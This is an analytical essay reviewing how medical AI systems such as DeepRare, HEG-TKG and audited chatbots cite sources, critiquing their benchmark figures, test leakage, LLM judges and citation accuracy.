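The *Nature* version, *An agentic system for rare disease diagnosis with traceable reasoning* (2026), covers nine datasets and 2,919 diseases. For patients described by HPO terms, DeepRare's average Recall@1 (the share of cases in which it ranked the true disease first) was 57.18%, compared with 33.39% for the next best method, the LLM Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its reasoning mode. GPT-4o classified whether suggestions matched the true disease, and specialists who checked 240 cases agreed with it in 88% of them.

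The average gives seven public datasets equal weight, although the smallest has 40 cases and the largest 2,283. DeepRare scored between 70% and 73% on three of them but only 29.19% on 1,875 cases from a Boston hospital, whose records are closer to everyday practice. If every case counts equally, DeepRare gets about 44% of cases right at the first attempt and Claude about 28%. All the LLMs in the comparison date from February 2025 or earlier, so newer ones might narrow the gap.

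When a patient's DNA data are available, DeepRare runs Exomiser, an established program that ranks genetic variants by how likely they are to explain the symptoms. On 168 cases with such data, DeepRare's Recall@1 was 69.1%, against 55.9% for Exomiser alone. Because the host receives Exomiser's ranking as part of its input, the comparison measures what DeepRare adds to it. At a second hospital, in Hunan, the gain was smaller, from 58.0% to 63.6%.

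One patient in this group had poor vision and an abnormal retina. Exomiser ranked a blood disorder first and left the true disease, optic atrophy 1, out of its top five. DeepRare ranked optic atrophy 1 first because the patient had a variant that cuts short the protein made from the gene *OPA1*. The explanation, as printed, cites no publications. For a patient like this, the decisive evidence is in the DNA, and a paper would mainly confirm what the gene does.

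Zhao and colleagues also compared DeepRare with five physicians, each with more than ten years' experience of rare diseases, on 163 cases. The Next Web's *How an AI system beat experienced doctors at diagnosing rare diseases* reports that DeepRare's first suggestion was correct in 64.4% of cases, against 54.6% for the physicians, and that the figures rose to 79% and 66% when three suggestions counted. The difference on the first suggestion is 16 cases.

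The physicians could use search engines but not AI tools. According to Global Genes' *AI System Has Potential to Shorten Rare Disease Diagnostic Odyssey* (2026), the task was to identify diseases from complex symptom lists, but a figure legend by Zhao and colleagues mentions unprocessed outpatient notes. Either way, the physicians could not examine the patients, ask them questions or order tests, which is much of what a specialist does. The result is good evidence that DeepRare handles written descriptions well, but weaker evidence about whether a clinic using it would reach more correct diagnoses. BMJ's *Reasoning Based AI in Rare Disease Diagnosis* describes the clinical impact as still unproven.

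DeepRare has been online since July 2025, and more than 600 medical institutions have registered, according to The Next Web. The online version can reuse stored results for up to a month, and it updates its copies of Orphanet monthly and OMIM weekly. A correction to an Orphanet entry could therefore take several weeks to affect a diagnosis, but unlike a classifier such as RAD, DeepRare would not need retraining to use it.

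### What the reviewers of the references judged

The figure that journalists most often quote for DeepRare's references, 95.4%, is the average accuracy per case in a review by ten senior physicians who specialise in rare diseases. The median was 100%. Zhao and colleagues drew 180 cases at random from the system's results on eight datasets, and three of the physicians judged each case independently. The physicians saw the patient's details, the diagnoses and the reference list, and counted a reference as accurate if it was reliable and directly relevant to the system's final diagnosis.

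Later accounts describe this result more broadly. The abstract of *An agentic system for rare disease diagnosis with traceable reasoning* reports 95.4% agreement on the system's "reasoning chains", and The Next Web reports that physicians endorsed the reasoning 95.4% of the time. *AI Tool Sets New Standard in Diagnosing Rare Diseases* comes closer to describing what the physicians did, which was to judge each reference for reliability and relevance.

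A reference can meet this standard without having influenced the diagnosis. For example, an Orphanet page about OTC deficiency is reliable and directly relevant to a diagnosis of OTC deficiency, even if the host produced that diagnosis from parametric memory. The physicians saw only the finished answer, so they could not judge whether the references had influenced it.

Relevance is also a weaker standard than citation correctness, because a page can be about the right disease and still not support the sentence that cites it. In the baby's case, for example, DeepRare wrote that severe maple syrup urine disease can cause swelling of the brain, but cited a reference about methylmalonic acidemia.

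The diagnosis also did not have to be right for physicians to accept its references. On the public datasets, none of DeepRare's five suggestions was the true disease in an average of 32.5% of cases. If DeepRare missed the same share of the 180 cases in the review, then even if every rejected reference came from the missed cases, physicians must have accepted about 86% of the references there, given the overall average of 95.4%. A clinician who finds the references reliable and relevant has therefore learned little about whether the patient has the disease.

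Some of the rejected references had web addresses that the system invented when it had no real link. The others fitted a wrong diagnosis and were unrelated to the patient's true disease. By the stated definition, the physicians should have accepted this second kind, because the references were relevant to the system's own conclusion. At least some physicians apparently judged relevance to the patient's disease instead, so the 95.4% probably mixes two standards.

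### Two hundred wrong answers

DeepRare can misdiagnose a case even when its sources are sound. Zhao and colleagues took 200 cases in which the true disease was missing from the system's top five diagnoses, and three specialists sorted them by the main error. In 82 cases (41%), DeepRare reasoned in an orderly way but gave some findings too much weight and others too little. In 77 (38.5%), it chose a disease that closely resembles the true one but has a different molecular cause. In another 31 (15.5%), it named a related disease with the same underlying pathology as the true one. Factual errors in the reasoning accounted for only five cases, and misuse of retrieved evidence for another five.

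If this classification is right, checking the facts and sources would have exposed the main error in only about 5% of the failures. No literature search could have told many of the lookalike diseases apart. One child had the facial features and slow growth typical of Cornelia de Lange syndrome, and DeepRare ranked that syndrome first, but the child had a disorder of the gene *CTCF*, which produces a very similar appearance. The specialists considered DeepRare's answer the best possible from the symptoms, and only a genetic test could have corrected it.

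Another patient's record listed focal segmental glomerulosclerosis, a scarring of the kidney's filters, as its first finding, and this was also the diagnosis. DeepRare treated it as one symptom among many and ranked CREST syndrome, a form of scleroderma, first. The five references in its output were OMIM and Orphanet entries on scleroderma, sarcoidosis, familial Mediterranean fever and Alport syndrome, and each fit the disease it accompanied. The third suggestion, polyarteritis nodosa, had no reference, only a note that the retrieved excerpts did not cover it. The host must have taken that disease from another tool or from parametric memory.

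DeepRare produced its worst reference list for a patient with hypophosphatasia, a metabolic bone disease. The patient's record showed skeletal damage and low alkaline phosphatase, a blood enzyme, a combination that strongly suggests the disease. DeepRare gave more weight to an antibody that is common in autoimmune disease and proposed Sjögren syndrome. It cited papers with the PMIDs 12345678, 23456789, 34567890 and 1234567. These numbers look like placeholders but happen to belong to real records: one on population policy, two on head and neck cancer, and one on the psychological effects of castration and oestrogen therapy.

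DeepRare's host writes the reference list itself instead of pointing to identifiers in a store, so it can produce an identifier that no search returned. A link check will pass that identifier if the record exists. Zhao and colleagues use this same pair of findings, the enzyme and the antibody, to illustrate errors of weighing. If they counted the case as a weighing error, its useless references are not included in the five cases of misused evidence, and that count understates how often the citations were bad.

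### What the added components change

Despite these weaknesses, the workflow has a large effect on the diagnoses. DeepSeek-V3 alone had an average Recall@1 of 26.99%, which rose to 56.94% with the full DeepRare workflow. With GPT-4o as the host model, the average rose from 26.11% to 54.67%. These comparisons test everything DeepRare adds together, and they rule out the possibility that the host only attaches citations to answers it would have given anyway.

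To find out which of the additions mattered, Zhao and colleagues also ran parts of the system separately. The table gives Recall@1 in per cent, with GPT-4o as the LLM in the first four rows and DeepSeek-V3 in the last.

| Test set | LLM alone | With case search only | With tools and self-review, no case search | Full DeepRare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMS, a German clinic (88 cases) | 47.72 | 47.72 | 50.00 | 54.54 |
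| LIRICAL, from published papers (370) | 31.08 | 41.35 | 39.46 | 51.62 |
| MME, from published papers (40) | 2.50 | 62.50 | 42.50 | 72.50 |
| RAMEDIS, uploaded by researchers (624) | 35.47 | 70.03 | 36.85 | 73.23 |
| Xinhua Hospital, diseases absent from the case bank (153) | 26.14 | 30.71 | 30.71 | 37.25 |

On RAMEDIS, nearly all of the improvement came from searching for similar cases. Case search alone added 34.56 points, while the tools and self-review, which include the search for papers, added 1.38. But on the German clinic's patients, case search alone changed nothing.

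The "tools" in the fourth column include PhenoBrain, PubCaseFinder and the literature search, so the gains there may not come from papers supplied to the host. On MME, PubCaseFinder alone reaches 40.00%, close to the 42.50% for all the tools and self-review together. Zhao and colleagues also tested a plain retrieval version of DeepSeek-V3. It averaged 31.31% over the seven public datasets, compared with 27.11% without retrieval, but did worse than the unaided model on four of them. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 33.03% alone and 27.51% with web search. Giving an LLM documents evidently does not explain most of DeepRare's advantage.

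A clinician may find it hard to trace a DeepRare diagnosis to its sources. The similar cases seem to have had the most influence on some datasets, but they appear in the printed examples as "Similar Case 1" or "Case 0", with no link or PMID. The OMIM and Orphanet entries have links or catalogue numbers, although they may have contributed much less. Most of the case bank comes from published reports, so DeepRare could presumably show the original publication for many of these patients.

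To find out whether a particular paper or case affected a patient's diagnosis, a tester would have to block it and rerun the whole process. This is harder than with a fixed prompt because the search may return a different page in its place, and the change may alter the tentative list of diagnoses and therefore the queries for the second search. Web results also vary from day to day, so the tester would need to use saved search results.

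### Whether the search could find the test cases

Another possible explanation for the large gains on MME and RAMEDIS is that DeepRare found reports on the test patients themselves. The MME and LIRICAL cases come from published papers. DeepRare searches PubMed and the web, and its case bank consists largely of published case reports. If it retrieves the report on the patient it is diagnosing, it will find the diagnosis there.

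As a precaution, Zhao and colleagues removed from the case bank any case identical to a test case. For the Boston and Xinhua records, they tested on recent cases and put only older ones in the bank. They also assembled the Xinhua subset in the table's last row from cases whose true disease no patient in the bank has.

Removing exact matches is a weak safeguard, because two people coding the same case report may choose slightly different HPO terms, so the two versions would not match exactly. Zhao and colleagues note that for MME and RAMEDIS the bank holds "substantially similar" cases. The date split may also have a gap. They merged repeat visits by the same patient in the Xinhua records but do not mention doing so for the Boston records, so an earlier admission of a test patient could have ended up in the bank. They also describe no filter to stop the web and PubMed searches from retrieving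 the papers the test cases came from.

None of this proves that DeepRare found the answers. Plain retrieval did raise DeepSeek-V3's score on MME from 5.00% to 42.50% while lowering it on most other datasets, which would fit that explanation. But MME has only 40 cases, and patients in published reports often have textbook symptoms that are easy to match to a disease entry.

Hospital patients give a safer estimate of what the workflow adds, because most of them have no published report for DeepRare to find. With DeepSeek-V3 as the host, DeepRare gained about 15 points over the model alone on the German and Boston patients and 16 on the Xinhua patients. It gained 11 points on the Xinhua patients whose diseases were not in the bank. These gains are substantial but well below the 30 points in the overall comparison.

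A leak would also distort any measurement of how much the sources affect the diagnosis. If DeepRare retrieved a test patient's own case report, removing that report might well change the diagnosis, and the citation would count as faithful. A new patient has no such report, so the system might depend much more on parametric memory in the clinic than in the test.

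## HEG-TKG: a knowledge graph in which facts carry publication numbers

DeepRare's host writes its own reference list, so it can cite a PMID that no search returned. HEG-TKG (Hierarchical Evidence-Grounded Temporal Knowledge Graphs), described in an April 2026 preprint, attaches a source to each fact in advance, usually a PMID. The LLM receives the fact and the number together and only has to copy the number into its answer.

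The system covers six diseases, in three pairs that doctors can confuse. Myasthenia gravis and Lambert-Eaton myasthenic syndrome both cause weakness by disrupting the signals from nerve to muscle. Duchenne and Becker muscular dystrophy come from faults in the same gene, but Becker progresses more slowly. Guillain-Barré syndrome and chronic inflammatory demyelinating polyneuropathy (CIDP) both damage the nerves of the limbs. Guillain-Barré peaks within about four weeks, whereas CIDP develops over eight weeks or more.

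A clinician describes the patient and names two possible diagnoses, and GPT-4.1 writes a comparison, a timeline or a treatment plan. HEG-TKG therefore helps clinicians choose between two diagnoses they are already considering, a much narrower task than DeepRare's search across thousands of diseases.

### From an abstract to a sentence

The preprint's first author wrote scripts that took facts from clinical guidelines, OMIM, Orphanet, and GeneReviews, a collection of expert summaries of genetic diseases. If a fact from a research paper conflicts with one of these curated facts, the program discards the paper's version. This guards against misread papers, but it would also keep out a new finding that overturns a guideline. The developers acknowledge that they did not track updates to the curated sources.

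The other facts come from PubMed. The developers started with 4,512 records and narrowed them to 2,011 abstracts, and the finished graph cites 987 papers. One claim in their worked example is that myasthenia gravis causes fluctuating weakness in the muscles of the eyes and throat. Its source is a 2019 article in *Neurologic Clinics* (PMID 30470270).

An LLM first screens each abstract for facts worth extracting. Two LLMs then separately extract each fact as a subject, a type of link and an object, with supporting words from the abstract. Software maps the names to UMLS codes, and 18 rules correct typical mistakes, such as a link that records a nerve test as a treatment for the disease it helps to diagnose. The software then merges identical facts into one link that lists all their PMIDs.

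When a doctor asks how to tell myasthenia gravis from Lambert-Eaton syndrome, HEG-TKG adds the link to GPT-4.1's prompt as a line of text with its PMID, its grade and the supporting words. GPT-4.1 writes the claim and puts "PMID:30470270, SILVER" after it.

Each link has one of three grades. It is GOLD if it comes from a curated source or if a paper independently confirms a curated fact, SILVER if both LLMs extracted it or at least two papers support it, and BRONZE if it comes from one LLM and one paper. The graph has 231 GOLD links, 629 SILVER and 5,456 BRONZE, so 86% are in the lowest grade. A SILVER link can depend on one small study if both LLMs extracted it from the same abstract. Their agreement means the abstract probably does state the fact, but the fact may still be wrong.

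*ChronoMedKG*, a much larger graph that also stores PMIDs and timing, filters its facts more strictly. Its pipeline extracted 13 million facts and kept 460,497 of them, about 3.5%, after checks that included agreement between several LLMs. The graph covers 10,852 diseases.

HEG-TKG also attaches ages and stages to 1,280 of its facts. For example, it places the loss of walking at 9 to 13 years in Duchenne and at 16 or later in Becker, so a boy who still walks at 14 is more likely to have Becker. Some of these ages are more exact than their sources because the program converts phrases to numbers. "Late teens" becomes 17–19 years, and "early childhood" becomes 1–5 years according to one part of the preprint and 2–6 according to another. A reader who follows the PMID will find the phrase in the paper but not the numbers.

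The main queries select links by disease and link type, such as treatments, without using the patient's symptoms. Across the 36 test cases, they returned 26,139 links, or about 726 per case. They would return largely the same evidence for two patients with the same disease pair and the same kind of question, much as RAD uses one summary per disease for everyone. GPT-4.1 has to identify which of the returned links matter for the patient.

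### PMIDs that models produce from memory

The developers tested how well LLMs cite without such a graph by giving four of them 36 descriptions of patients with these diseases. None of the four, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced a relevant PMID. But the developers had not asked them for references, so the result is little evidence of how well they can cite.

The developers then told three models to cite a PMID for every clinical claim. In the best model's answers, 15.3% of the PMIDs were relevant. Most of the PMIDs the models produced belonged to real papers in unrelated fields. PubMed numbers its records in sequence, so almost any plausible eight-digit number belongs to some paper, as DeepRare's placeholder PMIDs did.

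A paper counted as relevant if it matched one of about 30 keywords, such as "complement" and "cardiomyopathy". A paper could match even if it covered a different disease or didn't support the claim, so the share of useful citations may have been even lower than 15.3%.

This is good evidence that LLMs cannot reliably recall PMIDs from parametric memory. It does not apply to systems that search PubMed before they answer, such as DeepRare. Physician reviewers accepted 95.4% of DeepRare's references. HEG-TKG's developers did not test a system of this kind. They argue that no reproducible one existed for this task, and that a live search returns different papers each time, which makes the answers harder to audit.

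### The same model with and without the graph

The main experiment gave GPT-4.1 the same 36 cases under three conditions: with no documents, with the ten closest passages that a RAG system found in GeneReviews, OMIM and the PubMed abstracts, and with links from HEG-TKG.

| Result | No documents | Text passages | HEG-TKG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected clinical features mentioned | 74.3% | 68.8% | 71.7% |
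| Claims with a PMID beside them | 0% | 0% | 37.2% |
| Average length in words | 827 | 866 | 1,246 |
| LLM judges' score for verifiability (out of 5) | 4.34 | 4.58 | 4.59 |
| The same score after a citation audit | 1.38 | 1.43 | 4.65 |

GPT-4.1 mentioned slightly more of the expected features with no documents than with the graph. It could evidently supply most of this medicine unaided, so the graph mainly added citations. On the Duchenne and Becker cases, coverage was lower with the graph, at 65.9% against 77.1%. However, a keyword program counted the features, and it often missed those that were worded differently.

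The text passages contained no PMIDs, so GPT-4.1 could hardly have cited any, and the prompt asked it only to name sources in phrases such as "per GeneReviews". The developers argue instead that the passages produced no citations because they lacked the graph's structure. Printing the PMID above each passage would have made the comparison fairer. The experiment shows that an LLM needs identifiers in its input to cite them, and either a graph or a plain document store can supply them.

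The instructions also differed in length and detail. GPT-4.1 with the graph received a long prompt asking for a detailed consultation note with a comparison table and advice on tests, while the prompt without documents was only two or three sentences long. This may explain why the answers with the graph were about 50% longer, and it makes any difference in completeness or practical usefulness hard to attribute to the graph.

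The last two rows of the table come from three older LLMs that acted as judges. In the first round, they rated the answers generated without documents 4.34 out of 5 for verifiability, although those answers contained no PMIDs and the scoring guide reserved the lowest score for answers with no citations. This is a strong reason not to use LLMs to grade references without a database check.

In the second round, the judges also received a report on each answer's PMIDs, and the scores for both conditions without PMIDs fell below 1.5. The developers attribute the drop to the report alone, but the new prompt also instructed the judges to give a low score if the report listed no PMIDs and a high score if most were real and relevant. The second round therefore mainly measures whether the judges followed that instruction.

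Three neurologists in Göttingen rated answers written with the graph and answers written without documents, without knowing which system had written them. The two senior specialists scored the graph's answers 1.65 and 1.30 points higher for verifiability, but one of them rated only 11 answers and had earlier helped revise 22 of the 36 case descriptions. The third neurologist, a first-year trainee, scored the graph's answers 0.67 points higher but objected to PMIDs on textbook facts such as antibody types. This smaller difference is uncertain because an earlier version of the preprint reports no significant difference for a neurologist with the same objection, probably the same person.

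The neurologists' scores confirm that doctors notice and value the references. The two senior neurologists agreed well about verifiability, with a correlation of 0.79 on the 11 answers they both rated. But their scores for whether a general practitioner could safely follow the advice were almost unrelated (−0.09).

### The Provenance Gap

The developers combine coverage and citation in a measure they call the Provenance Gap. For each answer they calculate

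PG = max(FC − r × ETS, 0)

FC is the share of expected clinical features that the answer mentions. ETS is the share of the answer's claims with a PMID beside them, and r is a weight for how reliable the citations are. A smaller gap is better. The average gap was 0.743 without documents, 0.688 with text passages and 0.366 with the graph, which is why the developers say HEG-TKG halves it.

The developers chose the weights: 0.97 for HEG-TKG, 0.80 for GPT-4.1 without documents and 0.50 for text passages. Only the first affected the results, because the other two conditions had an ETS of zero. The 0.97 reflects how easily a reader can look up the PMIDs, not whether the papers support the claims. In the developers' own audit, only 53% of the cited abstracts directly supported the claim. With that figure as the weight, the average gap for HEG-TKG would be about 0.52, a reduction of 30% instead of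 half.

The formula also rewards omissions. In one case on Duchenne and Becker dystrophy, the answer generated with the graph mentioned 38% of the expected features and had PMIDs beside 45% of its claims. Since 0.97 × 0.45 is more than 0.38, it scored a perfect 0. The answer generated without documents mentioned 75% of the features and scored a worse 0.75. A doctor might well have preferred the second answer, even without references.

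### What "100% verifiable" covers

The preprint reports "100% evidence verifiability". In an automatic lookup, every PMID the system cited (198 different ones in the later version of the preprint) belonged to a real paper in the right clinical field. This result is a clear improvement on PMIDs generated from memory, but the lookup did not cover claims without a PMID.

A typical answer contains 28 claims, about 10 of which have a PMID beside them. For the other 18, the developers point to a stored record of the links the system retrieved, where a reader could look for a match. Each case has about 726 links, so the record will often contain something similar. But a match found afterwards does not show where the claim came from, and the instructions encourage GPT-4.1 to add its own clinical knowledge.

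The developers estimate that checking an answer without references takes about 70 minutes, or 2.5 minutes per claim, and that HEG-TKG saves 50–64% of this time. If checking the 10 cited claims took no time, checking the other 18 would still take about 44 minutes, a saving of 37%. The rest of the estimated saving depends on how quickly a clinician can search the stored record, which the developers have not yet measured.

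For the later version of the preprint, the developers also checked whether the cited abstracts support the claims. They sampled 200 pairs of a claim and a PMID and used GPT-4.1 to compare each claim with the abstract. GPT-4.1 classified 106 abstracts (53%) as entailing the claim, 92 (46%) as neither supporting nor contradicting it, and two as contradicting it. In one of the two contradictions, the answer stated that about 6% of patients with myasthenia gravis have antibodies to a protein called MuSK, but the cited abstract gave 4.2%. In the other, the answer correctly stated that Guillain-Barré syndrome is at its worst after two to four weeks, but cited a review of CIDP.

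The developers emphasise that 99% of the claims were not contradicted. This is a very low standard, because a paper on an unrelated subject would not contradict a claim either. Most of the wrong-field PMIDs that other models produced from memory would probably meet it too.

The 53% may partly reflect how guideline abstracts are written. The developers note that these abstracts often describe only how the guideline is organised, while the relevant fact is in the full text. This may explain many of the failures among GOLD citations, none of which passed (0 of 7). It is a weaker explanation for SILVER and BRONZE, because the LLMs extracted those facts from abstracts and had to copy supporting words from them. Yet only 36% of SILVER citations and 67% of BRONZE citations had abstracts that entailed the claim. Some support must have been lost between the abstract and the final claim, perhaps when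 the LLMs misread an abstract, or when GPT-4.1 added details to a fact or put the wrong PMID beside it.

In one error, GPT-4.1 may have copied the wrong PMID from its instructions rather than from the graph. A senior neurologist noticed that a claim about recovery from Guillain-Barré syndrome cited a paper on myasthenia gravis of the eye muscles, with a GOLD label. The developers call this a retrieval error, but the same PMID, with the same GOLD label, appears in GPT-4.1's instructions as the example of how to format a citation.

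These results also rely on GPT-4.1 to audit claims that it wrote. Its verdicts matched the neurologist's on this paper and another she had flagged, which is reassuring. But a model could still judge its own wording too leniently, and having a person check a few dozen pairs would have shown how far to trust the 53%.

### Fifteen false statements

These checks all test whether a citation exists or supports its claim. To test whether the evidence affects what GPT-4.1 writes, the developers inserted 15 false statements into the evidence, five for each disease pair. Some swapped the antibody targets of myasthenia gravis and Lambert-Eaton syndrome, some swapped the ages at which boys with Duchenne and Becker dystrophy lose the ability to walk, and some named the wrong first treatment.

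GPT-4.1 gave the correct answer despite the false statement in 12 of the 15 cases (80%). In one case, about nerve conduction tests in CIDP, it mixed the false statement with correct information and contradicted itself. In the other two (13%), it repeated the false statement. With so few cases, the true rate of resistance could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 93%. The rate may also differ between models. MedCounterFact, a benchmark built on altered medical evidence, can help show this.

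The developers regard the resistance as a safeguard. An automatic pipeline will sometimes misread a paper, and a system that repeated whatever its graph contained would pass every such error on to the doctor. By this reasoning, 80% is a good result, but a higher figure would be better.

But the same result means that in 12 of 15 cases the inserted evidence did not determine the answer. HEG-TKG's main advantage is that a clinician can trace a claim to the paper behind it, and this is less useful if the claim would have been the same with different evidence. If GPT-4.1 relies on parametric memory whenever its memory and the evidence disagree, it may also do so when they agree, and then the PMID beside a correct claim is a post-rationalization.

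Both interpretations are compatible with the 12 correct answers, and which one matters more depends on why the evidence conflicts with what the model learned. Suppose a large trial finds that a standard drug harms patients, and the hospital adds this finding to the graph. For an LLM whose training ended before the trial, the finding resembles one of the 15 false statements, because it contradicts nearly all the relevant training data. If the model rejected true updates at the same rate, four out of five would not change its advice. A true update might be more likely to change the advice, since several papers and a new guideline would support it. The developers did not test this, and a similar experiment with true findings published after the model's training would be at least as useful as one with false statements.

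The developers attribute the 12 correct answers to parametric memory, but the experiment cannot establish this. If the correct links were still in the prompt, the false statement was one line among several hundred, some of which contradicted it. GPT-4.1 might have rejected the false statement because of those other lines, in which case the sources did determine the answer. It is also possible that any single line had little effect on the model's output.

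Removing the correct links and leaving only the false statement would help to separate these explanations. If GPT-4.1 still answered correctly, the knowledge must have come from its weights. Parametric memory seems the more likely explanation for most of these cases, because the false statements contradicted standard textbook facts and GPT-4.1 had covered the same diseases just as well without any documents.

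That choice of facts also limits how far the 80% applies. Clinicians most need a literature system for rare or recent facts, which an LLM has learned less about. For such facts, the LLM would probably resist fewer errors and follow the sources more closely, so the system would be more traceable but also more easily misled.

Both errors that GPT-4.1 repeated concerned corticosteroids, which are anti-inflammatory drugs. One was that they speed up muscle damage in Duchenne dystrophy, where they are a standard treatment. The other was that they are the first-line treatment for Guillain-Barré syndrome and that intravenous immunoglobulin, an established treatment, is ineffective. The developers infer that models follow evidence more readily on treatment than on other matters.

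Two cases are too few to support that. Another possible explanation is the prompt for treatment questions, which tells GPT-4.1 to list treatments in order of their grade and so gives the graph more authority. The same false statements might have had less effect under the prompt for differential diagnosis. These were the most dangerous statements to repeat, since a doctor might act on them directly.

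According to the preprint, all 15 errors were detectable because each false statement remained traceable to a PMID. However, GPT-4.1 answered 12 of the cases correctly, so those answers contained no error to detect. To catch the two errors it repeated, a clinician would have to doubt the claim, open the cited paper and notice that the claim is not there. The neurologists in Göttingen rated only ordinary answers, so the experiment shows that the errors could be traced, but not how often a doctor in a 15-minute consultation would trace them.

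The developers also claim that text-based RAG offers neither this resistance nor the ability to trace an error. But all three conditions used GPT-4.1, so any resistance that came from its weights would also be present with text passages. And if each passage had a PMID, a clinician could trace an error the same way.

Following a PMID also exposes only errors the pipeline made in reading a paper, which the clinician can find by comparing the paper with the claim. If the paper itself is wrong, for example because its authors made up the data, it still matches the claim, and the clinician would need other studies or a retraction notice to discover the mistake.

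## SourceCheckup and later audits: does the cited source support the claim?

HEG-TKG's developers had GPT-4.1 compare 200 claims with the abstracts cited beside them, and it found support for about half. Other researchers have run larger, similar audits on general chatbots and standard medical RAG systems, and in some, doctors checked the verdicts. Most of these audits use medical questions instead of patient cases, so they test citations for general statements, such as which antibody suggests which disease, but not the step from those statements to one person's diagnosis.

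### How SourceCheckup grades an answer

*How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced SourceCheckup, an automated procedure for testing medical citations. GPT-4 writes a question based on a web page, and the chatbot under test must return a short answer with a list of web addresses as sources. The 1,200 pages came in equal numbers from the Mayo Clinic's information for patients, UpToDate (a reference work for doctors) and AskDocs (a Reddit forum for medical questions).

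GPT-4 then splits the answer into statements that a reader could check separately. For example, a sentence giving the rate of iron-overload disease for both men and women with a certain gene variant becomes two statements, one for each sex. A program downloads every page on the chatbot's list, and GPT-4 judges whether each page contains the information needed to support each statement.

Suppose a chatbot explains in five statements how doctors diagnose coeliac disease, an immune reaction to gluten, and cites two pages. GPT-4 checks each statement against each page, which produces ten verdicts.

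| Statement | Page A supports it | Page B supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The usual first test is a blood test for certain antibodies | Yes | No |
| The patient should keep eating gluten until the test | Yes | No |
| A biopsy of the small intestine usually confirms the diagnosis | Yes | Yes |
| Iron-deficiency anaemia can be the only sign | No | Yes |
| Antibody levels return to normal within six months of a gluten-free diet | No | No |

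A statement passes if at least one page supports it. Four of the five pass, so support per statement is 80%. Support per answer counts only answers in which every statement passes, so this answer fails.

The two measures can differ greatly or not at all. Ten answers like this one would score 80% per statement and 0% per answer. If eight of the ten were fully supported and the other two had no support, both scores would be 80%. The per-statement score matters more to a reader who checks one sentence at random, and the per-answer score matters more to a reader who acts on the whole answer.

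SourceCheckup passes a statement if any page on the list supports it, even if the footnote beside the statement points to a different page. Wu and colleagues chose this lenient rule because some chatbots put a footnote after each statement and others put all their links at the end. The procedure is strict, however, in requiring a single page to support the whole statement. It would fail a conclusion that follows only from two pages read together, as diagnostic conclusions often do.

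### Scores for the chatbots of 2024 and 2025

Wu and colleagues tested five models in January 2024. Only GPT-4 with Bing search could look anything up. The other four had to produce web addresses from what they had learned in training.

| Model | Links that opened | Statements with support | Answers with full support |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with search | 99.2% | 69.4% | 54.3% |
| GPT-4 | 69.2% | 42.2% | 22.7% |
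| Claude 2.1 | 62.1% | 25.2% | 13.7% |
| Mistral Medium | 53.6% | 21.9% | 12.4% |
| Gemini Pro | 41.3% | 14.3% | 7.6% |

Search almost eliminated dead links in GPT-4's answers, but about 30% of statements still lacked support from the cited sources. These unsupported statements were concentrated in certain answers. In 54.3% of answers, every statement was supported. GPT-4 with search made about six statements per answer, so if each had an independent 69.4% chance of support, only about 11% of answers would have been fully supported.

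This is in large part because GPT-4 with search gave no sources in more than 20% of its answers, even though the prompt asked for them. If those answers were as long as the others, then at least 87% of the statements in the remaining answers were supported, and at least 68% of those answers were fully supported. A missing reference is also less misleading than a wrong one, because the reader can see that it is missing.

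Sources fully supported close to 80% of this model's answers to questions from Mayo Clinic pages, but only about 30% of its answers to questions from the Reddit forum. A single page usually answers a Mayo Clinic question, whereas forum questions, which are more like a patient's case, are open-ended and may need several sources.

The published version, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (*Nature Communications*, 2025), covers seven models, 800 questions and 58,000 statement-source pairs. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers lacked full support, and some sources contradicted the statements. GPT-4o with web search did about as well as GPT-4 with search. Roughly 30% of its statements were unsupported, and nearly half of its answers were not fully supported. These are all older models, and the percentages may not hold for their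 successors.

### How far to trust an automated judge

To test GPT-4 as a judge for the 2024 preprint, three doctors judged whether the source supported the statement in 284 pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of the doctors 88% of the time, while the doctors agreed with each other 85% of the time on average. Comparing these two figures slightly favours GPT-4, because a majority vote cancels out some individual mistakes. GPT-4's agreement with individual doctors also averaged about 85%, so on this test it judged about as well as a doctor.

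Wu and colleagues also had doctors recheck 110 pairs for which GPT-4 had found no support in any source, and the doctors confirmed 105 of them. Most of the statements GPT-4 judged unsupported therefore do lack support, but this check could not detect cases where GPT-4 had wrongly accepted a source.

Raw agreement can look high by chance. If two judges each approve 90% of pairs, they will agree on 82% of them even if they decide at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

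κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. With 88% agreement, κ would be 0.76 if each judge approved half of the pairs, but only 0.33 if each approved 90%.

*MedCite* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) used kappa to measure how well several automated judges agreed with doctors. GPT-4o scored about 0.41, while doctors agreed with each other at 0.83 on whether the sources fully supported a statement and 0.66 on whether a single source supported it at least partly. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, did better than GPT-4o, at 0.59 and 0.54. Classifiers built to recognise entailment in medical text did worst, at 0.26 or less. These results are less reassuring than the 88%, although partial support is harder to judge than a plain yes or no.

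Human readers also disagree about whether a source supports a claim. In *Med-V1*, Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026) had three people with biomedical training rate 100 pairs, each made up of a claim and an abstract, on a five-point scale from strong contradiction to strong agreement. The three then discussed their differences and agreed on a joint rating for each pair. Their individual ratings had matched the joint rating on only 54, 57 and 69 pairs. When the scale was reduced to support, contradiction or neither, the matches rose to between 73 and 78.

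Many disputes concern claims with several parts. One claim in the benchmarks Jin and colleagues used lists four treatments as effective for post-traumatic stress disorder, but its source discusses only two of them. The official label is "not enough information", but "partial support" seems just as reasonable. An audit's figure of 70% support might therefore be noticeably different under another rule for such claims.

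### Citations from newer chatbots

Several studies have since tested newer chatbots, but some did not check whether the cited sources support the claims. *Trust, truth and transparency* examined nine chatbots on information about surgery. All nine gave some references when asked, but four of them, including ChatGPT-5 in its standard mode, gave none otherwise.

*Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* compared the details of each citation, including minor ones, with the PubMed record and found 49.34% fully correct. The study presents this as an upper limit on reliability because it did not test whether the cited papers support the claims. A small typing error makes a citation count as incorrect, just as an invented title does, so some of the incorrect citations would still lead a reader to the right paper.

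Jin and colleagues built Med-V1, a small LLM that rates how well a paper's title and abstract support a claim, using the five-point scale. They trained it on 1.5 million examples that larger LLMs had generated and labelled. On five sets of test questions it averaged 73% accuracy, about the same as GPT-5, and it cost much less to run.

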